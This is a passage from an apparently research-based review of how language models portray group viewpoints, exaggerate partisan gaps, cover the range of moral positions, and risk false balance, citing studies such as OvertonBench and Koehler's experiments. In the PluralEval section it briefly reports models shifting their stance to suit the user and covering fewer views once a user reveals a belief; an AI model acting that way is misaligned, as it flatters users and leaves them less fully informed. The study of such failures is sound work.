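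Wang and colleagues tested whether the models' answers were closer to those of real group members or to outsiders' imitations of them. They removed explicit identity words from every answer and converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For each model answer, they then found the nearest member's answer and the nearest imitation. If the imitations were closer on average, the model was portraying the group as outsiders do. Because such measures can mislead, they repeated the comparison with five other measures, including word overlap and positions on a five-point scale.

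The first question was what it is like to have the identity in American society. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The models were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Two questions on political issues gave 48 comparisons per identity. The models resembled outsiders in 32 of these for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, 26 for women, and only 15 for White people. The effect disappeared on narrower tasks, such as saying whether a message was offensive.

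In one example, GPT-4 took the role of a person with impaired vision to answer a question about immigration. It remarked that it could not fully see pictures of crowds at the border, which put the focus on the person's disability instead of on immigration. A model that made the same mistake when presenting a disability-rights campaigner's case against assisted dying might describe at length what it is like to be disabled and hardly mention the law.

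The models' answers also varied less than those of real group members on nearly every measure. In a hundred answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually used only three of the five points on the scale. When models answered as non-binary people, they often produced complaints that others ignored their pronouns. Real participants' answers varied more. One participant used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who qualifies as non-binary.

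These results show whose writing a model's text resembles, but not whether members of the group would reject it. Resemblance is close to the standard Yeomans used for human partisans. The groups are also demographic. People with impaired vision share no position on immigration, whereas opponents of assisted dying at least share a conclusion, and many have published arguments for it.

More recent work suggests that the loss of variety persists. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) reports party-specific errors and too little variation within groups when models stood in for residents in an experiment on affordable housing. *DOCKET* (2026) compared model-written comments on proposed American regulations with comments submitted by real people and organisations. Between 83% and 92% of the models' claims had a counterpart on a similar subject in the real comments. But where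 a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, the model agreed with labor groups less often than with any other group. The size of this gap is uncertain, because labor's agreement rate was 0.29 to 0.51 below the others when scored by one judge model and 0.07 to 0.27 below when scored by a second.

Labor's demands were unusual to begin with. Human claims from other proceedings at the same agencies agreed with labor 14% of the time and with the other groups 23% to 36% of the time. The explanation in *DOCKET* is that models side with the typical commenter, who does not ask for the safety measures that labor groups want. Someone relying on such a model could get a competent comment on the right subject without learning what the unions wanted.

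### Exaggerated distance between the sides

Models can also place two camps too far apart. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on ten scales from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey. One scale runs from 1 for government health insurance to 7 for private insurance. The researchers compared the models' placements with where Democrats and Republicans had placed themselves, and with where human respondents had placed the two parties.

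Jeoung and colleagues modelled the predicted Republican position as *R* + γ(*R* − *D*), where *R* and *D* are the real positions of the average Republican and the average Democrat. The prediction is accurate when γ is zero, and a positive γ moves Republicans away from Democrats in proportion to the real gap. Human guessers had an average γ of 0.44. The models ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini, with GPT-4 at 0.89. If the real averages were 4.5 for Republicans and 3.5 for Democrats, the predicted Republican average would be 4.94 for humans, 5.39 for GPT-4, and 6.16 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini.

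The values varied widely between questions. Part of the exaggeration may also come from asking about a party but comparing the answer with its voters' views, since a party's programme can be more extreme than its average supporter's views. This is a reason not to treat all of γ as error, although it cannot explain why models exaggerated more than people who answered the same question. Newer models have since replaced all six.

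Models' advantage at estimating survey percentages does not keep them from caricaturing views when they describe them. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, found the same tendency in a model playing a partisan. They had GPT-4o answer six questions about environmentally friendly consumption as a typical Republican and as a typical Democrat, and put the same questions to 500 real partisans. On a five-point scale where higher means greener, Republicans averaged 3.73 and the Republican bot scored 3.08. Democrats averaged 4.15 and their bot scored 4.58. The gap between the bots was 1.49 points, about three and a half times the real gap of 0.42.

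Even so, the Republican bot was closer to real Republicans than Democrats' own guesses were. After a ten-minute conversation with the other party's bot, participants' estimates of that party's views became more accurate by an average of 0.39 points. This result had no control group, so it is weaker than the study's experimental findings about warmth between the parties. It still shows that a distorted portrayal can inform a reader whose own beliefs are less accurate. Participants talked only with the other side's bot, so the study doesn't show whether Republicans would accept the bot's portrayal of them.

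Models do not always exaggerate the differences between groups. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), models stood in for people judging the accuracy of political headlines. GPT-5.2 came closest to matching the direction and size of the real differences between ideological groups, a Gemma model understated them, and a Llama model showed none. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) found that some models separated Democrats from Republicans more sharply than survey respondents reported, while others mainly underestimated people's contact with Republicans. In *DEBATE* (2025), the opinions of role-playing agents converged much more during discussion than those of human groups did.

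Better models may not solve the problem. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave seven open-weight models 200,000 invented personas and found broader and more polarised ideological shifts in the larger models. According to *Personas Are Not People* (2026), Xiao and colleagues found that the models most faithful to each individual persona produced the most polarised populations. A possible explanation is that a model treats "conservative" as an instruction to be conservative about everything, while real conservatives disagree with their own side on some questions.

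### Causes and attempted remedies

Wang and colleagues attribute misportrayal to the training text. Few web pages record who wrote them, so when a phrase such as "a blind person" appears, the author may well be an outsider. This would explain why models did so badly at portraying White people, who rarely mention their own race, and non-binary people, about whom others write a great deal. It remains a hypothesis, since the study did not measure who wrote the text. If it is right, models should misportray some normative positions more than others. Catholic bishops have published their case against assisted dying at length and under their own name. Old people who want to die because they are tired of life have published far less, so a model will have learned about them largely from others.

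One remedy is to replace the demographic label with a name. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) suggests that explicit descriptors such as "a Hispanic woman" may trigger stereotypes more readily than names do. When Wang and colleagues replaced "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, and did the same for other groups, the answers for Black men and women often moved closer to what members of those groups had written, with exceptions. Names helped less for White people. Because a name doesn't signal that someone opposes assisted dying, the nearest equivalent for that view would be to give the model passages that opponents have written. The name experiment does not test this.

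Flattening probably has a different cause. Training rewards a model for predicting the most probable text, so less probable answers rarely appear. Preference training, in which people or models score the answers, may narrow the range further, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it made the GPT models especially uniform. But preference training can't be the whole explanation, because one of the open-weight models they tested, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, also flattened groups, even though its makers had removed moralising answers from its training data.

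Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often, did not help much. By 1.4, GPT-4 was producing gibberish, and its answers still varied less than people's on every measure of meaning. Richer personas also have limits. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes a method that reweights invented personas to match real people's personality traits. This brought them about 32% closer to the human data than the best earlier set, but it did not address misportrayal or flattening. *Personas Are Not People* blames treating identity as a fixed attribute, when real people behave differently in different contexts, and argues that extra detail will not fix this. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) recommends having the model estimate a population's distribution of opinions directly instead of simulating individuals.

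Jeoung and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt to reduce exaggeration: a warning about stereotyping, a request for reasons, and a request to revise the first answer using the warning. They measured κ, which rises as a model overweights the answer that most distinguishes one party from the other. On the election survey, GPT-4's κ fell from 115 to 27 with the warning, 33 with reasons and 25 with revision, compared with 18 in the real data. But Llama 3 8B started at 11, already below the real figure, and the warning raised it to 17. A lower κ also does not guarantee that the model portrays the parties' average positions more accurately. The warning is worth trying because it adds only a few sentences to the prompt, but evaluators would have to check the result against survey data for each model.

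### Rawls and Nozick in a society of shapes

A model could avoid all these errors on familiar topics by repeating good descriptions from its training text. To test for more than recall, Asghari and Biały (*Triangles, Justice, and AI*, 2025) invented a society of sentient geometric shapes. Shapes with fewer angles can join the Highest Council more easily, and no shape chooses how many angles it gets. They asked seven models what would make this society just according to John Rawls and according to Robert Nozick.

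Rawls held that inequalities are acceptable only if everyone has fair equality of opportunity and the arrangement most benefits the worst off. Nozick held that any level of inequality can be just if people acquired and exchanged what they have without violating anyone's rights. Asghari and Biały measured how predictable famous passages by each philosopher were to four language models. For all four, the passages were far more predictable than an obscure quotation, so the models had evidently been trained on both philosophers' work. Asghari and Biały had found no earlier discussion of either philosopher in terms of geometric shapes, so a model had to work out how to apply their views to shapes.

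| Model | Recalled Rawls | Applied Rawls | Recalled Nozick | Applied Nozick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gemma 2 27B | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | yes | no | no |
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Qwen2.5 7B | yes | partly | no | no |
| QwQ 32B | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | no | yes | yes |

Asghari and Biały graded the answers. Models that described a theory well did not always apply it well, or vice versa. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described Rawls's theory correctly but offered proposals that were not specifically Rawlsian, while Gemma 2 27B described Nozick's theory poorly but still applied it correctly. The worst answers confused the two philosophers' views. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, attributed Rawls's "justice as fairness" and difference principle to Nozick.

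QwQ, the only model in the group trained specifically to reason, did best. Its answer on Rawls first proposed help for shapes with many angles, then corrected itself and said that Rawls would let triangles keep their advantage if the Council they dominated made life better for pentagons and hexagons. On Nozick, it concluded that an unequal Council could be just if nobody's rights had been violated, and noted that the theory fits the case awkwardly because Nozick wrote mainly about property and exchange.

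The grading was lenient in places. Llama 3.1 8B got full credit for applying Rawls, although its answer got the scenario backwards and treated the shapes with fewer angles as the ones to help. Qwen2.5 7B made the same mistake and got partial credit. Asghari and Biały marked the answers themselves, as they would student essays, and acknowledge that a conversational style can make an answer seem more thoughtful. They also used only one scenario. All seven models date from 2024. Reasoning like QwQ's has since become standard, so current models would probably do better.

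Asghari and Biały could grade answers against books, but no single text settles what opponents of assisted dying would say about the ventilator or the morphine. Only opponents could grade a model's answers to those cases.

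## Which positions to include, and in which version

Opponents of assisted dying include a church with a written doctrine, philosophers with published arguments and many people who have never had to set out their reasons. A model asked for "the case against" must choose whose case to give and how many other positions to mention. Opponents can say whether they recognise their own view in the model's answer, but they may not notice that it leaves out someone else's.

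### Three versions of one position

A position can mean what its holders' institutions teach, the reasons most holders give, or the best defence anyone has given of it. On euthanasia, the Catholic Church teaches that intentionally ending a patient's life is wrong whatever the motive. A parishioner who agrees may say only that life is a gift from God, or may talk about an elderly relative who hated being a burden. In 1992 the philosopher David Velleman argued, without relying on God or a ban on killing, that an option can harm even the people who decline it. Once patients can ask to die, those who don't ask have in effect chosen to go on living, and may feel obliged to justify that choice to the people caring for them.

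These versions lead to different conclusions about new cases. If a law protected every patient from pressure, the Church would still oppose it, but Velleman's argument would be much weaker. Someone can accept his argument and still think that helping a particular patient to die can be right. A reader who knew only Velleman's argument would badly misjudge what the parishioner thinks of a law with excellent safeguards.

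Philosophers who study fallacies have named some of the ways a writer can pick the wrong version of a view. *Don’t Feed The Trolls* (Aikin and Casey, 2014) describes the straw man, weak man and hollow man, which make a view look worse, and adds the iron man, which makes it look better. "Steel man" is a looser, popular term.

| Name | What the writer does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Straw man | Distorts a view, then refutes the distortion | "Opponents want dying people to suffer, which is cruel" |
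| Weak man | Refutes the poorest of a side's real arguments and implies that the rest are no better | "Opponents say a prognosis can be wrong, but a second opinion solves that" |
| Hollow man | Invents a silly view and credits it to nobody in particular | "Some say doctors must keep every patient alive at any cost" |
| Steel man | Builds the strongest case for a view | Velleman's argument, offered as the best case for a ban |
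| Iron man | Makes someone's argument stronger than it was | Velleman's argument, offered as what the parishioner meant |

The weak man is the hardest of these for a panel of people who hold the position to catch, because the argument is real and they may well agree with it. In one of Aikin and Casey's examples, supporters of local food argue that it saves fuel, avoids intensive fertiliser use and sustains local farms. A critic shows that the fuel savings are tiny and calls the whole movement crazy. A report that gives only the fuel argument can lead readers to the same conclusion, even though it doesn't try to refute anyone.

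A hollow man is a position that nobody actually holds. Writers usually introduce it with a phrase like "some say", which hides this. Language models readily write "some argue that", so an evaluator can ask the model to name a person or organisation that holds the view, and then check whether they do.

### When the strongest version misleads

Aikin and Casey's clearest case of an iron man comes from American politics. In an interview broadcast in January 2012, Lesley Stahl of CBS asked Eric Cantor, a Republican leader in the House of Representatives, how the party's view that taxes should never rise fitted with Ronald Reagan having raised them during a recession. Cantor denied that Reagan had ever raised taxes. The blogger Jim Hoft then defended Cantor by noting that the top rate of income tax fell from 70% to 28% under Reagan. The party's doctrine, its representative's words and the best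 available defence were therefore three different claims.

Hoft attributed to Cantor a more defensible claim than the one Cantor had made. This made Stahl look dishonest for stating a correct fact.

Aikin and Casey give four conditions under which strengthening an argument is a fallacy: the improved argument may be unlikely to be relevant or to succeed, there may not be enough time to improve it, improving it may encourage the speaker to keep arguing badly, or it may make earlier critics look as if they had attacked a straw man. The last condition matters most for a report on two sides. If a model presents Velleman's argument as what opponents of assisted dying generally think, supporters who have spent years answering religious objections will seem to have missed the point.

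There are also good reasons to give the strongest version. Aikin and Casey accept that people learn more from a capable opponent, even one they have to construct, and that charitable interpretation can help underrepresented groups be heard. Presenting a view through the reasons people usually give for it can be unfair, because most people could not defend well their reasons for most of their opinions, including the true ones. Few people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer could describe the studies. This is more unfair when a report compares one side's typical reasons with the other side's best arguments, such as a parishioner's remark about God with a bioethicist's account of autonomy.

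Attributing each version to its source resolves much of the conflict. An argument introduced with "Velleman argues" is a steel man, but the same words become an iron man when introduced with "opponents believe". On assisted dying, "the Church teaches" is accurate but "Catholics believe" is not, because many Catholics support legalizing it. When a user asks what the sides say, the model should start with the reasons people on each side commonly give, then present the strongest argument under its author's name. If the user asks which side has the better case, the model should reverse that order. It should treat both sides the same way in either case.

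### Restating an opponent before replying

Rapoport and Dennett expected a fair restatement to make the other side more willing to listen. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, tested whether it at least impresses onlookers. (Younis also notes that people often call Dennett's rule "steel-manning", although it asks only for a clear and fair restatement and not for an improved one.)

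In three experiments with 200 people each, participants read six exchanges about which of two charities deserved a donation. Speaker A gave two arguments for one charity. Speaker B restated them accurately, misrepresented them or did not mention them, and then gave the same argument for the other charity in every condition. On seven-point scales, participants rated B 0.39 points less trustworthy when B misrepresented A's arguments than when B restated them accurately, and 0.35 points less than when B did not mention them. They rated B's reply less reasonable by 0.74 and 0.67 points, respectively. Accurate restatement did no better on either measure than not mentioning the arguments. Neither accurate restatement nor misrepresentation had a detectable effect on how persuasive B was or which charity participants would choose.

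B may have gained nothing because B restated A's arguments without rebutting them. Younis cites earlier research in which messages that raised and rebutted opposing arguments did gain credibility. Also, the participants were bystanders, while Rapoport and Dennett were mainly concerned with the person whose view is restated.

Readers will find it harder to penalize a model for misrepresenting a view. Younis's participants had just read A's own words, so they could compare. Someone who asks a model why people oppose assisted dying usually has nothing to compare the answer with, and may trust a caricature as much as a faithful account. So high trust among general readers is poor evidence that a model has described a view correctly.

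### Coverage and validity

The Overton window is the range of positions a society treats as acceptable at a given time. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, used the idea to define Overton pluralism, the aim that one answer should present the whole range of reasonable views on a question. They distinguished it from steerable pluralism, where a model can adopt a particular perspective on request, and from distributional pluralism, where the frequencies of a model's answers match a population's opinions. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Whether a popular moral view can still be unreasonable is a separate dispute.

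Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of work up to mid-October, give two formulas for measuring range. Let *P* be the set of views that people hold on a question and *A* the set of views in the answer. Then:

coverage = |*A* ∩ *P*| / |*P*|

validity = |*A* ∩ *P*| / |*A*|

The numerator in both is the number of views in the answer that people do hold. Suppose that people in some country hold five views on assisted dying:

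- allow it for the terminally ill;
- allow it for anyone whose suffering is unbearable;
- allow it for healthy old people who are tired of life;
- ban it because killing is wrong;
- ban it because it endangers vulnerable people.

A model's answer gives the first view and both reasons for a ban, and adds that doctors should decide without asking the patient, which nobody in this country thinks. Its coverage is 3/5, or 0.60, and its validity is 3/4, or 0.75. If the model adds the "tired of life" view and three more invented views, coverage rises to 4/5, or 0.80, but validity falls to 4/8, or 0.50, so someone who looked only at coverage would think the answer had improved.

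Repetition can also distort the figures. If the original answer restated one of its real views in two other wordings, and a grader counted each as a separate view, validity would rise from 0.75 to 5/6, or about 0.83, although the reader would learn nothing new. Wu and Bodhwani therefore call for merging paraphrases before counting.

A review of 70 works found little research that measures range against real people's views. Only four of the works met its criteria for Overton pluralism, and all four used a general population, with no separate tests for countries or subgroups.

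### Asking people whether they feel represented

One of the four is OvertonBench, by Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. They recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party, and used 60 questions about politics, religion, family and other matters of value. The test works as follows:

1. Each participant gets three questions and writes a short statement of their own view on each.
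2. The participant reads eight models' answers and rates how well each represents that view, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
3. The participant votes "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other participants.
4. An algorithm groups people who voted alike, choosing the number of groups that separates them most cleanly.
5. A group counts as covered if its members' ratings of an answer average at least 4. The model's score for the question is the share of groups covered.

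People are grouped by their own votes, so two people who use different words for the same opinion can end up in the same group. The researchers also calculated a weighted score, in which each group counts in proportion to its size.

| Model | Score, all groups equal | Score, weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
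| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.43 |

These scores are adjusted for differences between questions. The typical answer made well under half of the groups feel represented. Even if a group counts as covered when any of the eight models satisfied it, the score is only 0.69. Most of the ranking is not meaningful, because only two models differed reliably from the average. Gemma was below it on both scores, and DeepSeek V3 was above it on the weighted score. The ranking also depended on the topic. o4-mini came first on the 15 political questions but second to last on the other 45, while DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the rest. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

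About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm split them into an average of seven groups for the general questions and nearly ten for the political ones, so some groups were tiny. On a question about carbon emissions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found three groups of 49, 3 and 8 people, so in the unweighted score the opinion of three participants counted as much as that of 49. A panel of 60 can also miss a view. If one person in a hundred holds it, the chance that nobody on the panel does is about 55%.

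The weighted scores show that models often failed to satisfy even the majority. A model that covered only the largest group's view on every question would have scored 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups are noisier, since people who share a view do not all agree on whether an answer represents it. Balanced answers may also have trouble making people feel "mostly represented". A supporter of strict gun control may not feel that way about a text that gives half its space to gun rights, however well it states the case for control.

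If so, this test could penalise models for being balanced. Raters in a separate study tended to see models with higher range scores as more politically slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between range and perceived neutrality. But with only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

Because panels are expensive, the researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict people's ratings on the political questions. They report an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results, but they calculated it by replacing the human ratings of one model at a time with its predictions and keeping the human ratings of the other seven. Ranking all eight models by the predicted scores in the paper gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26, which makes the automated version a doubtful substitute for the panel. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked seventh according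 to people but first according to Gemini.

### Checking whether a view is there

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) uses opinions that people have already posted online instead of panels. Its method, PluralEval, draws on about 1,200 Reddit threads, breaks the comments into single claims, and groups claims that make the same point. As Yang, Wenger and So (2026) describe it in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, a model then judges which of these groups an answer expresses. The score is the share of groups expressed, so it measures coverage but not how the people who hold those opinions feel about the answer.

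Earlier research had shown models shifting their own stance to suit the user. Mundada and colleagues found that models also covered fewer of other people's views once the user had revealed a belief. Someone who mentions opposing assisted dying when asking for an overview may therefore get a less complete one than someone who states no view.

One peer reviewer raised two problems with the method that matter for moral questions. The first was that it records which views are present but not how common they are. Mundada and colleagues answered that they were following the usual convention for Overton pluralism. The second was that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and ideologically unrepresentative, and the researchers agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform. An area chair, who oversees the reviews, also asked for evidence that higher scores match what people perceive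 as a wide range of views.

A model used as a judge to count views can miscount them. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test built from structured online debates and Reddit discussions, found that leading models overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a text contains and misread sentences that concede a point to the other side. A judge that overcounts would reward paraphrases of one view as if they were separate views. A judge that misreads concessions might take "Supporters accept that some patients will feel pressure" as an argument against assisted dying.

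### Training a model for range

Developers can also train a model directly to cover multiple positions. In an earlier approach, *Modular Pluralism* (2024), a main model summarised contributions from several other models, each specialised in a particular community. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a single small model to do the whole task.

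The training data was a collection of social situations, each with a list of perspectives that a model had written and people had reviewed. The small model wrote several answers to each situation and received a reward for each answer. The largest component of the reward was for coverage, the share of the listed perspectives that the answer matched. A text-similarity program matched the perspectives and could use each one only once, so three paraphrases of one view could not earn credit for three views. Another component depended on the number of distinct perspectives in the answer, and a small one on correct formatting.

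The training worked well by its own measure, a test of whether answers expressed the listed perspectives. A three-billion-parameter model averaged 27.2 before training, when the researchers explicitly asked for several perspectives, and 46.7 after training, without being asked. The trained model also beat the modular approach and an OpenAI model several times its size.

But this reward doesn't measure validity. It doesn't directly penalize the model for including a perspective that nobody holds, as long as that perspective differs from the others in the answer. The listed perspectives also came from a model, so the training teaches one model to cover another's predictions of what people might believe. If the list left out the perspective of old people who are tired of life, the training wouldn't encourage the model to include it.

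Fu and colleagues also evaluated their models on OvertonBench with an automated judge, but reworded its instructions. Instead of estimating how well a participant would feel represented by the answer, the judge checked whether the answer contained a view that matched the participant's. The sentence "Disability-rights groups worry about pressure on vulnerable patients" contains a disability-rights campaigner's view, so it should pass the reworded test. The campaigner might still rate it 2 out of 5 for representation because it doesn't mention doctors who undervalue disabled people's lives. Scores under the two wordings are therefore not comparable, and an improvement under the new one shows only that the model mentions more views.

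The reworded question is still useful because it detects omission, while answers to the original question also reflect caricature and readers' annoyance at the space given to their opponents. An evaluator who asks both can tell a missing view from a badly stated one.

### The objection from long lists

Lengthening an answer can raise its coverage but not lower it. A model could list thirty positions on assisted dying, one per line, and score close to 1 without telling the reader which ones matter or why anyone holds them. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant pushes it towards longer answers that combine the content of several raw-model answers. A difference in coverage between two models may therefore partly reflect a difference in answer length.

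Validity answers only part of this objection. It penalises invented views, but a list of thirty genuine positions would have perfect validity.

Weighting positions by popularity shows how much of the surveyed population an answer represents. On OvertonBench's gun control question, participants fell into six groups. An answer that covers only the largest group (about 61% of participants) and a group with a mixed position (5%) scores 2/6, or 0.33, if all groups count equally, and 0.66 if they are weighted by size. Weighting also keeps the score from depending on how finely the researcher divides opinion. Wu and Bodhwani point out that with equal weights, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even though nobody has changed their mind. But a model can score well on the weighted measure while leaving out every small minority, so evaluators should publish both scores.

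A more direct reply is to limit the size of the answer. Yang and colleagues did this for creative tasks, such as thinking of unusual uses for a rope. They collected a reference set of human responses and measured how much of it a model's responses covered. They did the same for an equal number of responses from other people, so the models could not gain an advantage from quantity. On the unusual-uses task, the human sample covered 89% of the reference set, and the models averaged 35%.

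The worked example also shows why merging paraphrases matters. The human responses include "Lasso cattle" and "Lasso cows and steer" as separate items, so a model that suggests lassoing cattle gets credit for both. Its coverage is 3/4, but it would be 2/3 if the two items were merged.

For a report on a moral disagreement, the equivalent would be a word limit and a set of summaries that knowledgeable people had written within that limit. A model that listed thirty positions in 300 words would have ten words for each, probably too few for the people who hold a position to recognise it. None of these measures determines how many words a view should get. A minority position may need more space than a popular one because readers have never heard the reasons for it.

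### A criterion for version and range

Evaluators can check which version of a position an answer presents by labeling each argument as an institution's teaching, a common reason among people who hold the position, or a named author's case. They then check that the answer attributes the argument correctly, that the source makes it, and that the answer uses comparable versions for each side. For example, an answer that includes Velleman's argument passes if it attributes the argument to Velleman, rather than writing "most opponents believe", and gives supporters an argument of similar quality.

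To check whether a model's answer covers the range of positions, evaluators need a list of views that does not come from a model. They can ask a large panel for its views and reasons, add positions that organisations have published and the panel may have missed, and merge entries that say the same thing. People who know the subject then write summaries under the same word limit as the model. Let *C* and *V* be the coverage and validity of the model's answer, *C*ₕ and *V*ₕ the averages for the human summaries, and *d* a margin chosen in advance. The answer passes if *C* ≥ *C*ₕ − *d* and *V* ≥ *V*ₕ − *d*.

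Evaluators should publish the scores, the views each answer omits, and the share of the panel that holds each omitted view. Two answers can have the same coverage even if one omits the views of disability-rights campaigners and the other omits a view held by two people on the panel. The holders of each included view should then judge whether the answer states it fairly.

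## False balance on questions of fact

A model's answer can include every view people hold, state each one fairly, and still mislead readers about how much experts agree. A coverage score doesn't detect this, because it counts a fringe claim and an established finding as one view each. Most research on this failure, called false balance, concerns climate change and vaccines, where researchers can compare readers' beliefs with a known level of expert agreement.

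### Two sides of the climate story

The best-known study of false balance is Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004). They took a random sample of 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural fluctuations could explain it. Another 35% presented both views but stressed the human contribution. The rest were split almost evenly between articles that stressed doubts about the human contribution and articles that presented only the view that humans were contributing.

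Boykoff and Boykoff studied news articles, so their figures don't show what readers came to believe. False balance in climate coverage has also become less common. McAllister and colleagues (2021) examined 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five English-speaking countries, and judged that about 90% represented climate science accurately.

False balance has also been a problem in broadcasting. In 2011 the BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, published a review of the BBC's science coverage by the geneticist Steve Jones. He found that the BBC sometimes applied its impartiality rules too rigidly and gave marginal opinions undue attention. The BBC began running workshops on false balance for its reporters. In a 2014 follow-up, the Trust told programme makers to try to find out which view most scientists supported and to say so on air. In *The Distorting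 Reality of ‘False Balance’ in the Media*, vanden Heuvel remarked that false equivalence was common but that major media organisations rarely did anything about it.

Sharon Dunwoody, a scholar of science journalism, had proposed much the same remedy in 2005, calling it weight-of-evidence reporting. Reporters still describe the opposing views, but they also find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lies and tell the audience in a weight-of-evidence statement. The statement can help only if readers give it more weight than the disagreement they have just read about.

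### Blurred even by an exact count

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested that assumption under conditions that favoured it. Every participant saw a table showing how many experts took each side. Some also read one comment from each side, knowing that Koehler had picked the comments to represent both sides. He then asked participants to judge the experts' opinions rather than give their own.

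The first experts were film critics, who had largely agreed that five films were good and had been divided over five others. Participants saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each unnamed film had received, and estimated its overall score out of 100 on a review website. Koehler ran this study three times, with 195 to 301 people each time. In every run, participants who also read an extract from each film's best and worst reviews distinguished less sharply between the two groups of films. The standardised effects were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59, which are small to moderate. The largest came from the version in which participants had to rate each extract and so could not skip it. In that version, estimates for the good films averaged 84.0 with the opposed extracts and 88.9 without them, while estimates for the divided films hardly changed.

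Participants in the third version also rated how much the critics agreed in general. Those who had read opposing extracts gave ratings about one standard deviation lower than those who had seen only the tables. This item is somewhat ambiguous, because the extracts they had read did disagree.

Koehler's second study used the verdicts of a panel of economists at leading American universities. Each of 402 participants saw one of four statements, with the percentages below. The last column is calculated from those percentages.

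| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two random experts share an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | about 87% |
| Letting taxis raise prices at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | about 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant American wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | about 34% |
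| A higher federal minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | about 35% |

Koehler asked participants how much the experts agreed, how likely two random experts were to share an opinion, and how many of 20 further experts would agree with the statement. He combined the three answers into one measure. Adding the two comments lowered perceived agreement considerably on the first two statements and barely changed it on the others. It also made participants less inclined to think the experts agreed enough on the first two to guide government policy.

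The dissenting comments were mild. The economist who disagreed about taxi fares objected that efficiency is not the same as welfare, then added, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose." A reader who also knew that 86% of the panel agreed had little reason to think the question was controversial.

The comments' effect was clearest on the general question about agreement, weaker on the question about two random experts, and not statistically significant on the forecast for 20 further experts (p = 0.107). This matters for measuring false balance in a model's answers, because the comments may distort a reader's sense of dispute more than their idea of the actual numbers.

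Koehler proposed four mechanisms that could produce the effect:

- *Selection neglect.* People discount evidence too little for the way someone chose it. In an older experiment, participants watched an interview with a cruel prison guard and generalised to other guards, even when they knew the guard was unusual.
- *Partition dependence.* Two opposed comments suggest two camps, and people who divide a question into two options tend to drift towards giving each of them half.
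- *Conflict sensitivity.* Hearing a disagreement makes people less confident in general. People who hear both sides of a legal case, for instance, are less sure of their predictions than people who hear one, even though they are more often right.
- *Dilution.* Uninformative material weakens the influence of informative material beside it. Two comments that cancel out might do this to the table.

He thought dilution was the least likely explanation, because two typical film reviews, which didn't conflict, had not blurred judgements in the same way. The evidence for this is thin, since participants who read typical reviews scored between the other two groups and did not differ reliably from either.

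### Telling readers where the weight lies

Stating the weight of evidence may reduce false balance even if it does not cure it. Kohl and colleagues tested this in *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) by showing readers how experts were divided between conflicting claims. This removed some of the uncertainty the conflict had caused. Vague wording may do less. Koehler cites research in which telling readers that one expert was among the few who disagreed did not fully undo the effect of false balance. Koehler also cites a study in which figures worked better beside a photograph of scientists who held the majority view.

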